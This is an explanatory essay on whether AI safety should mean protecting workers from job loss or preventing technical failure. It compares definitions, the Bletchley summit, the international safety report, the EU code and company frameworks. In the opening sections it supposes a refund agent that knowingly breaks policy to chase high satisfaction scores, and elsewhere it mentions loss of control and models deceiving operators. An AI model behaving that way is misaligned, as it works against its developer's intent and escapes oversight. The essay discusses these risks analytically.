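# Should AI safety mean protecting people from economic displacement or from technical failure?

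## What does "safety" mean in each framing?

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent artificial intelligence from causing harm. The term usually refers to work on AI systems themselves, to keep them from malfunctioning, helping criminals or escaping human control. Some researchers, trade unions and commentators think this leaves out the harm most people are likely to experience first, which is losing their jobs. An AI system can cause that harm even when it does exactly what its makers want. On this view, protecting workers from displacement is part of AI safety, and may even be its main purpose.

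The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how many jobs AI will take and how likely people are to lose control of advanced systems, and partly about framing, meaning what to call a problem and what to count as part of it. These disputes are easy to confuse because everyone involved uses the word "safety", but they don't all mean the same thing by it.

### One product, three kinds of harm

Technical failure is harm caused when an AI system does not do what its developers or users intend. It ranges from everyday errors to loss of control, where AI systems act outside anyone's control and nobody can easily regain it. Much of the research on preventing technical failure is called alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour match what the people responsible for it intend. Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system. Economic displacement is the loss of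 jobs, wages or hiring because AI does work that employers used to pay people to do.

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent answer customers and pay refunds, and the agent starts paying people who aren't entitled to them. This is a technical failure, and it can have different causes. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from Google DeepMind, distinguishes mistakes, where a system causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, where it knowingly acts against its developer's intent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that equals people at almost all mental tasks.) The agent has made a mistake if it misreads the returns policy. It is misaligned if it knows the policy forbids the refunds but keeps paying them because it learned in training that refunds earn high satisfaction scores.

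Suppose instead that the agent follows the policy but a gang feeds it forged receipts. The harm is then misuse, though a forgery that any clerk would have spotted also points to a weakness in the system. Shah and colleagues warn that real cases often mix their categories.

Finally, suppose nothing goes wrong. The agent pays the right refunds and catches the forgeries, and the retailer no longer needs 400 of its service staff. An engineer who tested the product would call it safe, but it is the most harmful of the three versions for those 400 workers.

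Cuts on this scale do happen. According to Mynavi News' *生成AIでカスタマーサービス職の人員削減進む、2030年に半減予測も* (2026), Brinks Home went from about 800 call-centre staff to about 400 after it adopted AI. It avoided layoffs by moving many people to other departments and not replacing those who left. The call-centre jobs still disappeared, which is why the definition of displacement includes hiring that never happens. Such deep cuts are unusual, though. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 service leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which only 21% said their organisations had cut human agents because of AI, and the average cut among those organisations was 16.7%.

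The remedies also differ. Better testing reduces wrong refunds and identity checks reduce fraud, but neither helps the 400 workers, and better testing may even speed up their job losses. Until recently, generative AI was not good enough to displace many call-centre workers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Thousands of customer service workers face the axe as AI takes over* (2026); companies began cutting jobs once it improved. The 400 need a safety net, meaning public programmes, such as unemployment insurance, that protect people's income and basic needs when they lose work. Marinescu (2025) writes in *Resilient by Design* that its role, if AI raises unemployment only briefly, is to insure workers against lost income while helping them move to other sectors. Even a generous safety net may miss the people who lose their jobs. Many of those who lost work when the Commonwealth Bank of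 Australia brought AI into its chat support were contractors at a call centre outside Johannesburg, the Los Angeles Times reported.

In the phrase "safety net", safety is a condition of people, while in most technical writing it is a property of a machine. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define a safe AI system as one that is unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction, and they list labour-market effects separately, among the risks of AI's wider use in society. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) defines safety more narrowly in one respect, covering only unintended harm and leaving deliberate fraud to security specialists. Anyone who moves from "these workers are not safe" to "this is a problem for AI safety" has switched from one meaning to the other, which may be justified but needs an argument.

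The term "alignment" is similarly loose. The glossary in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lets it refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. If society's intentions are the standard, and society does not want 400 people out of work, then the perfect refund agent is arguably misaligned. Shah and colleagues avoid this result by tying misalignment to the developer's intent. Their narrower sense is more useful here because it distinguishes a system that disobeys from one that obeys an employer whose aims other people dislike.

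### The broad definition and its critics

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* for a definition wide enough to cover every version of the refund agent. Under their "Safety Conception", a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They list economic harms alongside bias, surveillance, terrorism and AI agents that act on their own.

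They expect many researchers to agree with this when asked, but show that researchers often talk and act as if something narrower were true. On one narrower view, the Catastrophic Conception, AI safety is only or mainly about catastrophic harms from future systems. On the other, the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the discipline that identifies hazards in engineered systems, estimates their likelihood and recommends ways to reduce the risk. A project that does not use engineering methods would then not count as AI safety, however much harm it might prevent.

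Harding and Kirk-Giannini choose between these views by asking which concept of AI safety it would be best to have. They say a good concept should explain why the work that everyone already calls AI safety forms a single field, and should help reduce the harm that AI does.

They argue that the Catastrophic Conception fails the test of unity because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, using techniques that mostly don't depend on the size of the danger. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because the text it learned from contained both. They argue that the Engineering Conception also fails because it excludes work that is plainly central to the field, such as theoretical research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to harm humans whatever their goals.

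One way to test how well each definition reduces harm is to imagine a research community organised around it. In a community that defines safety as preventing catastrophe, projects on present or smaller harms would be given lower priority before anyone had weighed their merits, and experts on those harms would be left out when governments asked for advice. Two teams could run much the same experiment on a current model, but only a team willing to connect it to future systems could present it as safety research. Companies could also talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation now.

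The case is persuasive for bias and misinformation and weaker for jobs. Hate speech and bomb recipes share a technical cause, so one line of research can help with both. The lost jobs don't share a cause with the wrong refunds, because they result from the system working well. The harm-reduction test also assumes part of its answer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that their broad community ranks projects purely by how much harm they are likely to prevent. Any community that managed this would do well, but they offer no evidence that a real field with a broad scope would rank projects this way.

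A definition this wide also invites the complaint that it has no limits. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it excludes plenty of work on the ethics of AI that is not about reducing harm, such as work on power and legitimacy, transparency valued for its own sake, justice for those whom AI has already harmed, and how AI could help people flourish. These exclusions answer the charge that the definition is trivial, but they are awkward for some advocates of workers, because who controls the pace of automation and who gets the savings are questions of power and fair shares as much as of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reduce the problem by allowing a piece of work to belong to several fields at once. They also note that safety researchers generally assume that the outcome they are trying to prevent is harmful. Nobody disputes that a bioweapon is harmful, but an economist will want to know what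 happened to prices and whether the workers found other jobs before saying the same of 400 redundancies.

The practical objection to a broad definition of safety is the workload. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, Albergotti (2024) asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers, check every product and cut carbon emissions. He argued that no single body could do it all, and that mixing the tasks would draw work on nuclear or biological danger into partisan fights. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the risks of AI for more than a decade, told him that different problems should have different names. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, answered that safety work had always been broad and had only recently been narrowed.

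The history of the term "safety" does not settle the question for either side. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, start from the meaning long used in industrial safety standards: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Systemic injustice and human extinction by a superintelligent machine are both additions to that meaning. They take no position on whether this broadening is progress. They argue that it pushes developers to state which harms they have considered, but that a field in which everything is a safety issue can no longer guide anyone's work.

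The published research also doesn't match the catastrophic picture. *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (Kasirzadeh, 2025) describes a review of 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety, of which only a very small fraction dealt explicitly with extinction. Most were about engineering problems and cybersecurity, so the review doesn't support the economic framing either. It probably understates the amount of work on extinction, because it leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of that writing appears.

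The narrowest usage comes from researchers who expect advanced AI, built with present methods, to kill almost everyone. Some of them call an AGI "safe" if deploying it carries no more than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. They set the threshold there because they think getting from near-certain disaster to even odds is most of the problem, and that a team able to build a powerful and useful AGI at even odds could soon push the risk far lower. They want the long-run future to go well, which they don't equate with preventing every harm from AI, and they treat safety as one part of that goal. Every version of the refund agent passes their test, including the one that gives money away. They may still think the 400 jobs matter, but they don't use the word "safety" for that concern.

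### Inclusion, priority and replacement

"AI safety should protect workers" can mean any of the following:

- **The inclusion claim:** economic displacement is one of the harms AI safety should cover.
- **The priority claim:** economic displacement should rank above technical failure within AI safety.
- **The replacement claim:** AI safety should be about economic displacement instead of technical failure.

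To count displacement as a safety problem under the broad definition, it is enough to show that it is a harm and that AI systems cause it. This argument doesn't establish that displacement should take priority over technical failure. That would require comparing how large and how likely each harm is, whether it can be reversed, and how much another researcher or another million dollars would help. Medicine covers both broken wrists and heart attacks, but a doctor can't decide which patient to see first from that fact alone. Those who want safety to mean protection from displacement instead of technical failure must also show that technical failure hardly matters, or that some other field will take it on.

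Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the worry that work on catastrophes would lose priority under their definition. They answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. They suspect that it doesn't, but they make no comparison to back this up, so their paper supports including other harms in AI safety but not ranking them above catastrophes.

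Writers do not always separate the claim that AI safety should include economic harm from the claim that it should prioritise it. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) asserts priority in its title, but its conclusion also makes the weaker claim that AI safety should include labour. A writer can also worry a great deal about the economy and still reject inclusion. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warns that believing advocates who say AI could kill us means missing real risks such as economic destabilisation, which comes close to a priority claim. Yet two years earlier he had objected to calling every harm from AI a safety issue. These positions are compatible because how much a problem matters is a separate question from what to call it.

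Others ask for both kinds of protection without saying which matters more. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has called for measures to protect workers from AI-driven job losses and for a new US body to oversee the most advanced AI research, according to Semafor's *Anthropic's Amodei calls for workers' rights over AI*. *AI时代如何避免收益和风险的不均* (Wang and Wu, 2026) argues that AI governance should deal with technical safety and the protection of workers together. It proposes limiting what AI agents may do with a customer's bank account and widening social insurance. Neither proposal requires replacing one kind of protection with the other, or even calling job loss a safety problem.

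### What a framing can change

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a definition helps or hurts people indirectly, through the decisions it influences. How a field is defined affects what researchers read, whom they work with and which of them governments treat as experts. Fearnley and Habli add that it also affects funding and the kinds of regulation that follow. For example, a grant-maker that adopted the broad definition could pay a labour economist to find out which call-centre workers will struggle to find new jobs, while one that adopted the strict definition would tell the economist to seek funding elsewhere.

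The effect is clearest in official bodies. The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in early 2025. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* described the new focus as harms with a clear perpetrator, such as cyberattacks and fraud, with bias explicitly out of scope. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* (2025) reported similar worries about what a narrow definition would leave out. Policy documents can also define safety more broadly. Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024) points out that the White House's 2022 blueprint dealt with discrimination under the heading of safe and effective systems.

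Applied to the retailer's agent, the definitions give quite different lists of what a safety body would look into:

| Definition | Wrong refunds | Fraud using the agent | 400 jobs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini's Safety Conception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety of a system in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unintended harm, as in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* | Yes | No | Doubtful: the employer chose it |
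| Harm with a clear perpetrator, as the Center for AI Policy described the British remit | No | Yes | No |
| The strict usage for AGI | No | No | No |

Changing the definition of safety does not change how many people lose their jobs to AI or how likely a system is to deceive its operators. Specialists in the inner workings of language models would not know how to run an insurance scheme just because unemployment counted as a safety issue. Labour ministries, courts and unions were at work long before anyone spoke of AI safety, and they can protect workers whether or not job loss is called a safety issue.

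Calling job loss a safety risk would not by itself give AI developers the power to address it. Shah and colleagues define structural risks as harms from the interplay of many people, organisations and AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour or one system's controls would have prevented. Displacement across a whole industry seems to fit. A single retailer can decide to keep its 400 staff, but the decision gets harder once all its competitors have cut theirs. Shah and colleagues left structural risks out of their plan because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which are much harder for an AI developer to supply than a safer model.

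## Have governments and AI companies counted job loss as a safety risk?

Researchers and governments have often named job loss among the risks of AI, but the EU's rules for AI developers do not specifically require testing for it, and the leading companies' safety rules leave it out. Job loss was once less firmly separated from AI safety. A research agenda with thousands of supporters listed the economy first, ten years before Google DeepMind set structural risks aside in its safety plan.

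### The 2015 research agenda

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark set out the work they thought AI needed beyond making systems more capable. They drafted it with input from people at a 2015 conference on the future of AI, and those who gave feedback included Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson. The paper became the basis of an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed.

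The short-term priorities begin with "Optimizing AI's Economic Impact", followed by law and ethics, then computer science. Russell and colleagues wanted forecasts of which jobs machines would take over, in what order, and how this would affect wages. They wanted researchers to compare remedies such as apprenticeships, labour-intensive infrastructure projects and changes to the minimum wage, taxes and the safety net. They also suggested research on basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They pointed to links between unemployment and unhappiness, self-doubt and isolation, and asked which policies and norms could break those links.

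The computer science priorities are close to what people now call technical safety. They cover proving that a system meets its specification, checking that the specification describes what people want, keeping attackers out, and keeping humans in control once the system is running.

The agenda is good evidence that prominent AI researchers saw job loss and technical failure as parts of the same task. It is weaker evidence that they saw job loss as a safety issue, because they described the whole task with the words "robust" and "beneficial". They also offered their lists as examples, so putting the economy first did not rank it above the other topics. The long-term priorities, which deal with machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks, have only technical headings and none for the economy, although such machines would presumably threaten far more jobs than the software of 2015.

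### The dispute over Bletchley

In November 2023 the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) addressed risks "such as misuse, loss of control and societal harms" from frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems.

Two days before the summit opened, more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners called it a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, coordinated the letter with the campaign groups Connected by Data and Open Rights Group. The signatories included American, European and international union federations, human rights organisations such as Amnesty International and Liberty, the technology organisation Mozilla, the AI Now Institute, academics and members of the House of Lords.

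They objected to the guest list, writing that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI while the companies that built frontier systems were helping to shape the rules for those systems. They also thought the agenda paid too much attention to speculation about remote existential risks. Abby Burke, Open Rights Group's policy manager, added in the group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that British public bodies were already using automated decisions in ways that exposed people to error and bias.

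The letter does not mention mass unemployment. Its example from working life is "being fired from your job by algorithm", which it lists with unfair loan decisions, biometric surveillance and predictive policing. That concerns how an employer makes decisions, and the job may still exist for somebody else. The letter comes closest to displacement when it describes small businesses and artists being squeezed out. It clearly makes the inclusion claim, but for a wide range of present harms, which the signatories said people must tackle "to make AI truly safe". They did not ask the government to drop future risks, and argued that dealing with present harms would lay the foundations for managing later ones.

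The summit's programme only partly supports their complaint about existential risk. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which collects the chairs' summaries of the first day, lists eight roundtables. Four covered risks from misuse, unpredictable leaps in capability, loss of control, and the use of frontier AI across society. The other four covered what developers, national governments, the international community and scientists should do. In the summary of the roundtable on loss of control, the chair accepted that current models posed no existential risk and called it unclear whether anyone could ever build systems that would substantially evade human control.

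The critics had a stronger case on workers. The roundtable on society covered crime, elections and global inequality, and its summary mentions unequal economic opportunities. Another summary calls for education and skills development. None of the eight summaries mentions job losses, wages or unemployment. The summaries are short lists of points, so somebody may have raised the subject without it being recorded, but it was evidently not a main theme.

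### From "Safety" to "Security"

The British government set up its AI Safety Institute in the same year. Meyer (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that the institute was originally concerned with security risks, such as chemical and biological weapons and the loss of control of a superintelligent AI, and partly with misinformation and bias. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also ruled out a focus on "bias or freedom of speech".

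People disagreed about how much had changed. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said the institute's work would stay the same, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. But The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted outside critics, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI.

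Kyle (2025) gave more detail on the institute's new remit in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. Other programmes in his department would deal with bias, while the institute would study risks from malicious people and risks that might come "from the models themselves". The remit still included loss of control, and was wider than the focus on harms with a clear perpetrator that the Center for AI Policy had suggested.

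The letter does not mention job loss. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle announced the institute's new name and described new jobs as one of the benefits AI would bring. The renaming removed bias from the institute's remit, but there is little sign that the remit had ever included job loss.

The wording of the AI Security Institute's remit would allow it to take up job loss. The institute says its mission is now to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It also provides the secretariat for an international report that has a section on labour markets.

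### Where the international report puts labour

The governments at Bletchley commissioned what became the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, now in its second edition. It has an advisory panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, and it sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

- **Malicious use** covers criminal content such as scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
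- **Malfunctions** cover unreliable systems and loss of control.
- **Systemic risks** come from the wide use of AI across society and the economy. They cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, which is people's ability to make and act on their own choices.

Labour is one of eight risks with its own section in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The first edition, in 2025, also discussed bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, but the 2026 report dropped these to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities and remain especially uncertain. It kept effects on jobs, which fit that description because economists still disagree about how large they will be. When the Australian government summarised the report, it chose labour market risks as its example of a systemic risk.

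The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is the strongest official support for including job loss in AI safety, but it makes no policy recommendations and doesn't oblige anyone to act. Its discussion of risk management is mostly about developers, who can layer several imperfect safeguards so that one catches what another misses. The report notes that this approach mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less for systemic risks. For labour, it discusses slowing deployment so that workers can adapt, favouring AI that creates new tasks for people, and collecting data on jobs and wages after deployment.

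### The European list

The European Union also uses the term "systemic risk", but with a different meaning. Its AI Act defines it as a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the Act's rules on such risks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. More than two dozen companies had signed the wider code by December 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The drafters of the safety chapter expected its obligations to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

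The code specifies four systemic risks that every developer under the chapter must assess:

1. attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials;
2. loss of control;
3. large-scale cyberattacks;
4. harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

None of these is economic. Job loss could fit only under "economic security", which an appendix includes in a long list of examples alongside privacy, the environment, mental health and non-human welfare. The code does not define the term.

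The appendix still requires a company to consider economic security, but the company may conclude that the risk is not systemic. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the same text, sets out the procedure. Besides the four specified risks, a developer must list other risks its model might pose, using the examples in the appendix. It then examines their nature and causes and decides which are systemic.

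Mass displacement might well qualify as a systemic risk. Such a risk must significantly affect the European market and be able to spread at scale through the businesses that build on a model. Job losses across an industry could meet both conditions. The risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities, which is harder to show. If a retailer can replace its call-centre staff with an older, cheaper model, a developer could argue that its newest model did not cause the job losses.

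### What the companies' frameworks cover

AI companies have written rules of their own in frontier safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will identify and respond to serious risks from its most advanced models. Many of these frameworks are built on "if-then" commitments, in which the company promises to add safeguards, withhold a model or stop developing it if the model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability. OpenAI's framework, for example, requires the company to stop further development at the "Critical" level until adequate safeguards are in place.

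The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the risks covered in 12 such frameworks as of late 2025. None of the frameworks includes economic displacement. The table below compares them with the two official lists.

| Risk | International report | EU code | 12 company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | Specified | Most |
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Specified | Most |
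| Manipulation | Malicious use | Specified | A few |
| Loss of control | Malfunction | Specified | A few by name; others cover related abilities |
| Loss of jobs or wages | Systemic risk | Not specified; "economic security" is an example to consider | None |

The safety frameworks of the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI company Cohere both mention unlawful discrimination, so a company can include a social harm in its framework if it chooses. A focus on catastrophes therefore does not fully explain why the frameworks leave out job loss.

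Half of the frameworks set a threshold for one kind of automation, a model's ability to carry out AI research or improve itself. The concern is that AI might advance faster than people can manage, not that researchers might lose their jobs. None of the frameworks sets a similar threshold for customer service, accounting or translation.

Companies can still address job loss outside their safety documents, as Anthropic has done by putting its proposals on work in a separate policy framework. Such a programme may help workers more than a line in a safety document would, but it does not give the people who decide whether to release a model a reason to hold it back.

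### Who must measure, and what must stop

The European code shows the practical difference between these classifications most clearly. For each of the four specified risks, a developer has to test its model, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and keep monitoring after release. It must also say in advance what level of risk it would accept. If a model exceeds that level, the developer has to reduce the risk and assess it again, and where necessary restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.

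The same duties would apply to job loss if a developer identified it as a systemic risk. The code lets companies use other criteria when levels of model capability don't suit an unlisted risk, so a developer could in theory set a limit based on employment. But each developer decides for itself whether job loss is a systemic risk, and few are likely to say it is, because they would then take on the duty to hold back a profitable product. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these rules, could press developers to consider job loss, because they must take account of relevant information it gives them.

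The deadlines for reporting serious incidents follow a similar pattern. The European Commission gives developers two days to report that a model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. They have 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. Firing a worker by algorithm might have to be reported if it broke such a law, but the retailer's lawful replacement of 400 service staff would not.

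The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats effects on labour mainly as a matter for policymakers, who can track AI adoption, wages, employment and the skills employers want. Tracking can show where people need help, but it does not require developers to change or delay anything.

Governments and AI companies have practical reasons to treat job loss differently from weapons risks. A laboratory can test before release whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. It is much harder to predict whether the model will put people out of work, since that depends on how employers use it and how the labour market responds. Tests on real work tasks give some indication of which occupations are exposed, but they don't reliably predict changes in employment or pay. By the time the effects appear in national statistics, many companies may be using several developers' models, and withdrawing one model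 would not bring the jobs back.

It is also unclear what a developer should do if a test showed a danger to jobs. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents and still sell it to the retailer, but it can't remove the model's ability to handle refunds without removing what the retailer is paying for. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that in the wider economy, too, risks to workers and gains in productivity often come from the same uses of AI. A threshold for displacement would therefore limit useful work as well as harm, and someone would have to decide how much useful work to give up to avoid the harm.

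## What is the case for making work the priority of AI safety?

A 2025 position paper makes the fullest case that job loss should rank above technical failure. Other writers argue that mass unemployment is more likely than an AI catastrophe, that talk of protecting humanity hides who gets hurt, or that the public never agreed to be replaced by machines. These arguments are stronger reasons to include job loss in AI safety than to put it first.

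### Six risks

*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* won Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty an Outstanding Position Paper award at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. They complain that safety researchers concentrate on misuse and on existential risk, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Hazra and colleagues think the greatest immediate risk may be the damage AI does to people's agency and dignity at work. They describe six risks:

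1. Competing companies build up technical debt, a programmers' term for the later cost of taking shortcuts now. They release poorly tested models, and society pays for it in errors, misuse and insecure jobs.
2. Employers are moving from AI that assists people to AI that replaces them, faster than workers can adapt. Highly skilled workers gain and less skilled workers lose.
3. A few companies and their investors take most of the gains. AI makes once-scarce skills plentiful, which lowers the pay of people who have them.
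4. Rich countries own the data centres and write the rules, so poorer countries come to depend on them.
5. Students and researchers who lean on AI learn less, and AI-written text is hard to detect.
6. Companies train models on copyrighted books and art without fair payment, then sell systems that compete with the people who made them.

Only the second, third and sixth risks are mainly about people losing work or pay. The first is partly about technical failure because it includes untested models that make things up, which safety engineers try to prevent.

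The evidence for the second risk also falls short of the claim. Hazra and colleagues cite nurses who fear that machines will devalue their training, an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant worked 55.8% faster, and a software company whose chief executive planned to hire no engineers in 2025. These examples don't show how many people lost work overall.

### Saving for a career that may not last

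Hazra and colleagues explain the economic harm with two theories about how people spread their spending over time. Under the life-cycle hypothesis, which economists Albert Ando and Franco Modigliani developed in 1963, people save while they work so they can live about as well in retirement.

Suppose a call-centre manager earns $60,000 a year from the age of 25 to 65 and expects to live to 85. If we ignore interest, tax and state pensions, she can spend $40,000 a year for the rest of her life by saving $20,000 in each working year. At 50 she loses her job to AI, and the best work she can find pays $40,000. She has saved $500,000 and will earn another $600,000, which has to last 35 years, so her spending falls to about $31,400 a year. The lower pay would have reduced her spending even if she had seen the change coming, but she could have spent $35,000 a year from the start and avoided the worse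 drop at 50.

The permanent income hypothesis, which Milton Friedman introduced in 1957, holds that people base their spending on the income they expect in the long run and largely ignore temporary ups and downs. A worker who expects to find another job within three months can borrow or use her savings and live much as before. She can't plan this way if she doesn't know whether AI has ended her occupation. Hazra and colleagues expect such workers to base their spending on current pay and save more in case things get worse.

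Under these theories, AI could harm even people who never lose their jobs, because they cut back on spending in case they do. *Nobel laureate economist warns AI jobs apocalypse fears could become a self-fulfilling prophesy* (Roytburg, 2026) reports economist Robert Shiller's warning that when millions of people act on gloomy expectations, their fear can help make those expectations come true. This is awkward for campaigners, whose warnings about mass job loss could add to the fear.

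The theories don't predict how large the harm will be, and Hazra and colleagues do not estimate it. The link to technical debt is also weak, because a thoroughly tested refund agent would make call-centre jobs just as insecure as a rushed one. If the problem is that workers can't predict their income, the obvious remedy is insurance.

### Six recommendations

Hazra and colleagues see some logic in slowing AI down but doubt it would work, because development could move to other countries. They recommend helping workers and AI companies adapt to each other instead. The table lists their six recommendations and what each would do for someone who loses their job to AI.

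| Recommendation | Help for a displaced worker |
|---|---|
| Expand unemployment insurance, other safety nets and retraining; make AI researchers consider job loss when they build automated systems | Direct |
| Increase competition and make models open, including their data and weights | Uncertain |
| Make clear whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and update detection policies in education and research | Little |
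| Require AI companies to watermark what their models produce | Little |
| Disclose training data, build tools to audit it and pay royalties to creators | Some, for creators |
| Give workers as well as AI companies a part in lobbying and policy | Indirect, through bargaining power |

Hazra and colleagues propose using hidden watermarks to identify AI-made content, mainly to protect democracy and public opinion. Watermarks might help some writers and illustrators if customers will pay more for human work. They would not help the retailer's 400 service staff, whose customers may already know they are talking to a machine.

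Openness could hurt displaced workers. Hazra and colleagues argue that workers are more likely to benefit from AI if a few giant companies don't control it, and competition might well spread the profits more widely. But competition also lowers the price of AI, and a free model that handles refunds gives more retailers a reason to replace their staff.

Hazra and colleagues favour a royalty scheme that uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared payment. It measures how much each creator's work adds to the result, averaged over all possible combinations of contributors. This would be fairer than the one-off $2,500 that HarperCollins offered authors for using a book as training data, which Hazra and colleagues consider inadequate. But a royalty pays an illustrator for pictures she has already made, and may not replace the commissions she no longer gets.

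Collective bargaining has a better record of dealing with displacement directly. Hazra and colleagues cite the Writers Guild of America, a union that has negotiated contracts covering the use of AI in scriptwriting.

### The "balanced position"

Hazra and colleagues describe three opposing views. Some people think that markets will adapt without help and that heavy regulation could slow the growth that creates new jobs. Others think AI safety should deal only with catastrophes because the stakes are highest there. A third group would rather researchers build systems that keep people in charge of decisions, since labour policies could soon be out of date.

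Hazra and colleagues directly address only one opposing view, that safety should be about catastrophes. They cite Kasirzadeh's argument that gradual economic damage could build up to a catastrophe. They also argue that people judge long-term catastrophic risks badly, so these risks can't be the only subject of AI safety. They call this "a balanced position" and write of an "additional need" to focus on work.

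Despite its title, the paper argues only that AI safety should include work. Someone who thought extinction mattered a hundred times more than unemployment could agree with all of it. The point that people judge distant risks poorly doesn't favour work either, because they may be underestimating those risks. Long-range employment forecasts are also unreliable.

The view that researchers should stick to technical solutions also raises the question of what an AI researcher would do differently if work came first. Hazra and colleagues ask researchers to address safeguards against job loss but don't explain what such a safeguard would look like. A later position paper, *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem* (2026), suggests the more definite task of forecasting AI's effects on jobs. These effects keep changing, partly in response to the forecasts, and machine learning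 researchers already study prediction problems of this kind. This gives them a way to contribute, but it doesn't show that they should do this before working on loss of control.

### The argument from probability

A comparison of the two dangers has to consider how likely each one is. Some people who take extinction seriously still think mass unemployment is much more likely. One set of estimates from 2024 gave a 30% to 50% chance that AI would cause sustained unemployment of about 20% or more within 20 years. It rated an AI catastrophe with hundreds of thousands or millions of deaths about a tenth as likely as that, and extinction about a tenth as likely as such a catastrophe.

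Unemployment can also kill. The researcher Harvey Brenner told the US Congress in 1979 that when unemployment rose by 1%, total American deaths rose by 2%, through causes such as heart disease, suicide and substance abuse. If this held in a long, deep global slump, tens of millions of people could die. People who make this argument compare a 50% chance of 50 million deaths fairly soon with a 0.5% chance of 5 billion deaths later.

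Multiplying each probability by the number of deaths gives 25 million expected deaths in both cases. So even on these figures the two dangers deserve equal attention, which is what the argument's supporters ask for. To rank unemployment first, they would need to show that work on it prevents more deaths for the same effort.

The figures are also weak. The probabilities are personal estimates, and Brenner's research did not cover the kind of slump that AI might cause. Other economists have found that overall death rates often fall during recessions, although people who lose their jobs do face a higher risk. The number of deaths would also depend on how governments responded, since benefits and health care can protect unemployed people. Counting expected deaths also leaves out the fact that a society can recover from a depression but not from extinction.

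Displacement may not be the nearer danger either. In September 2026, a day before Albergotti warned against letting fear of killer AI hide economic risks, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and developers to make it safe, so his warning is harder to dismiss as habitual pessimism.

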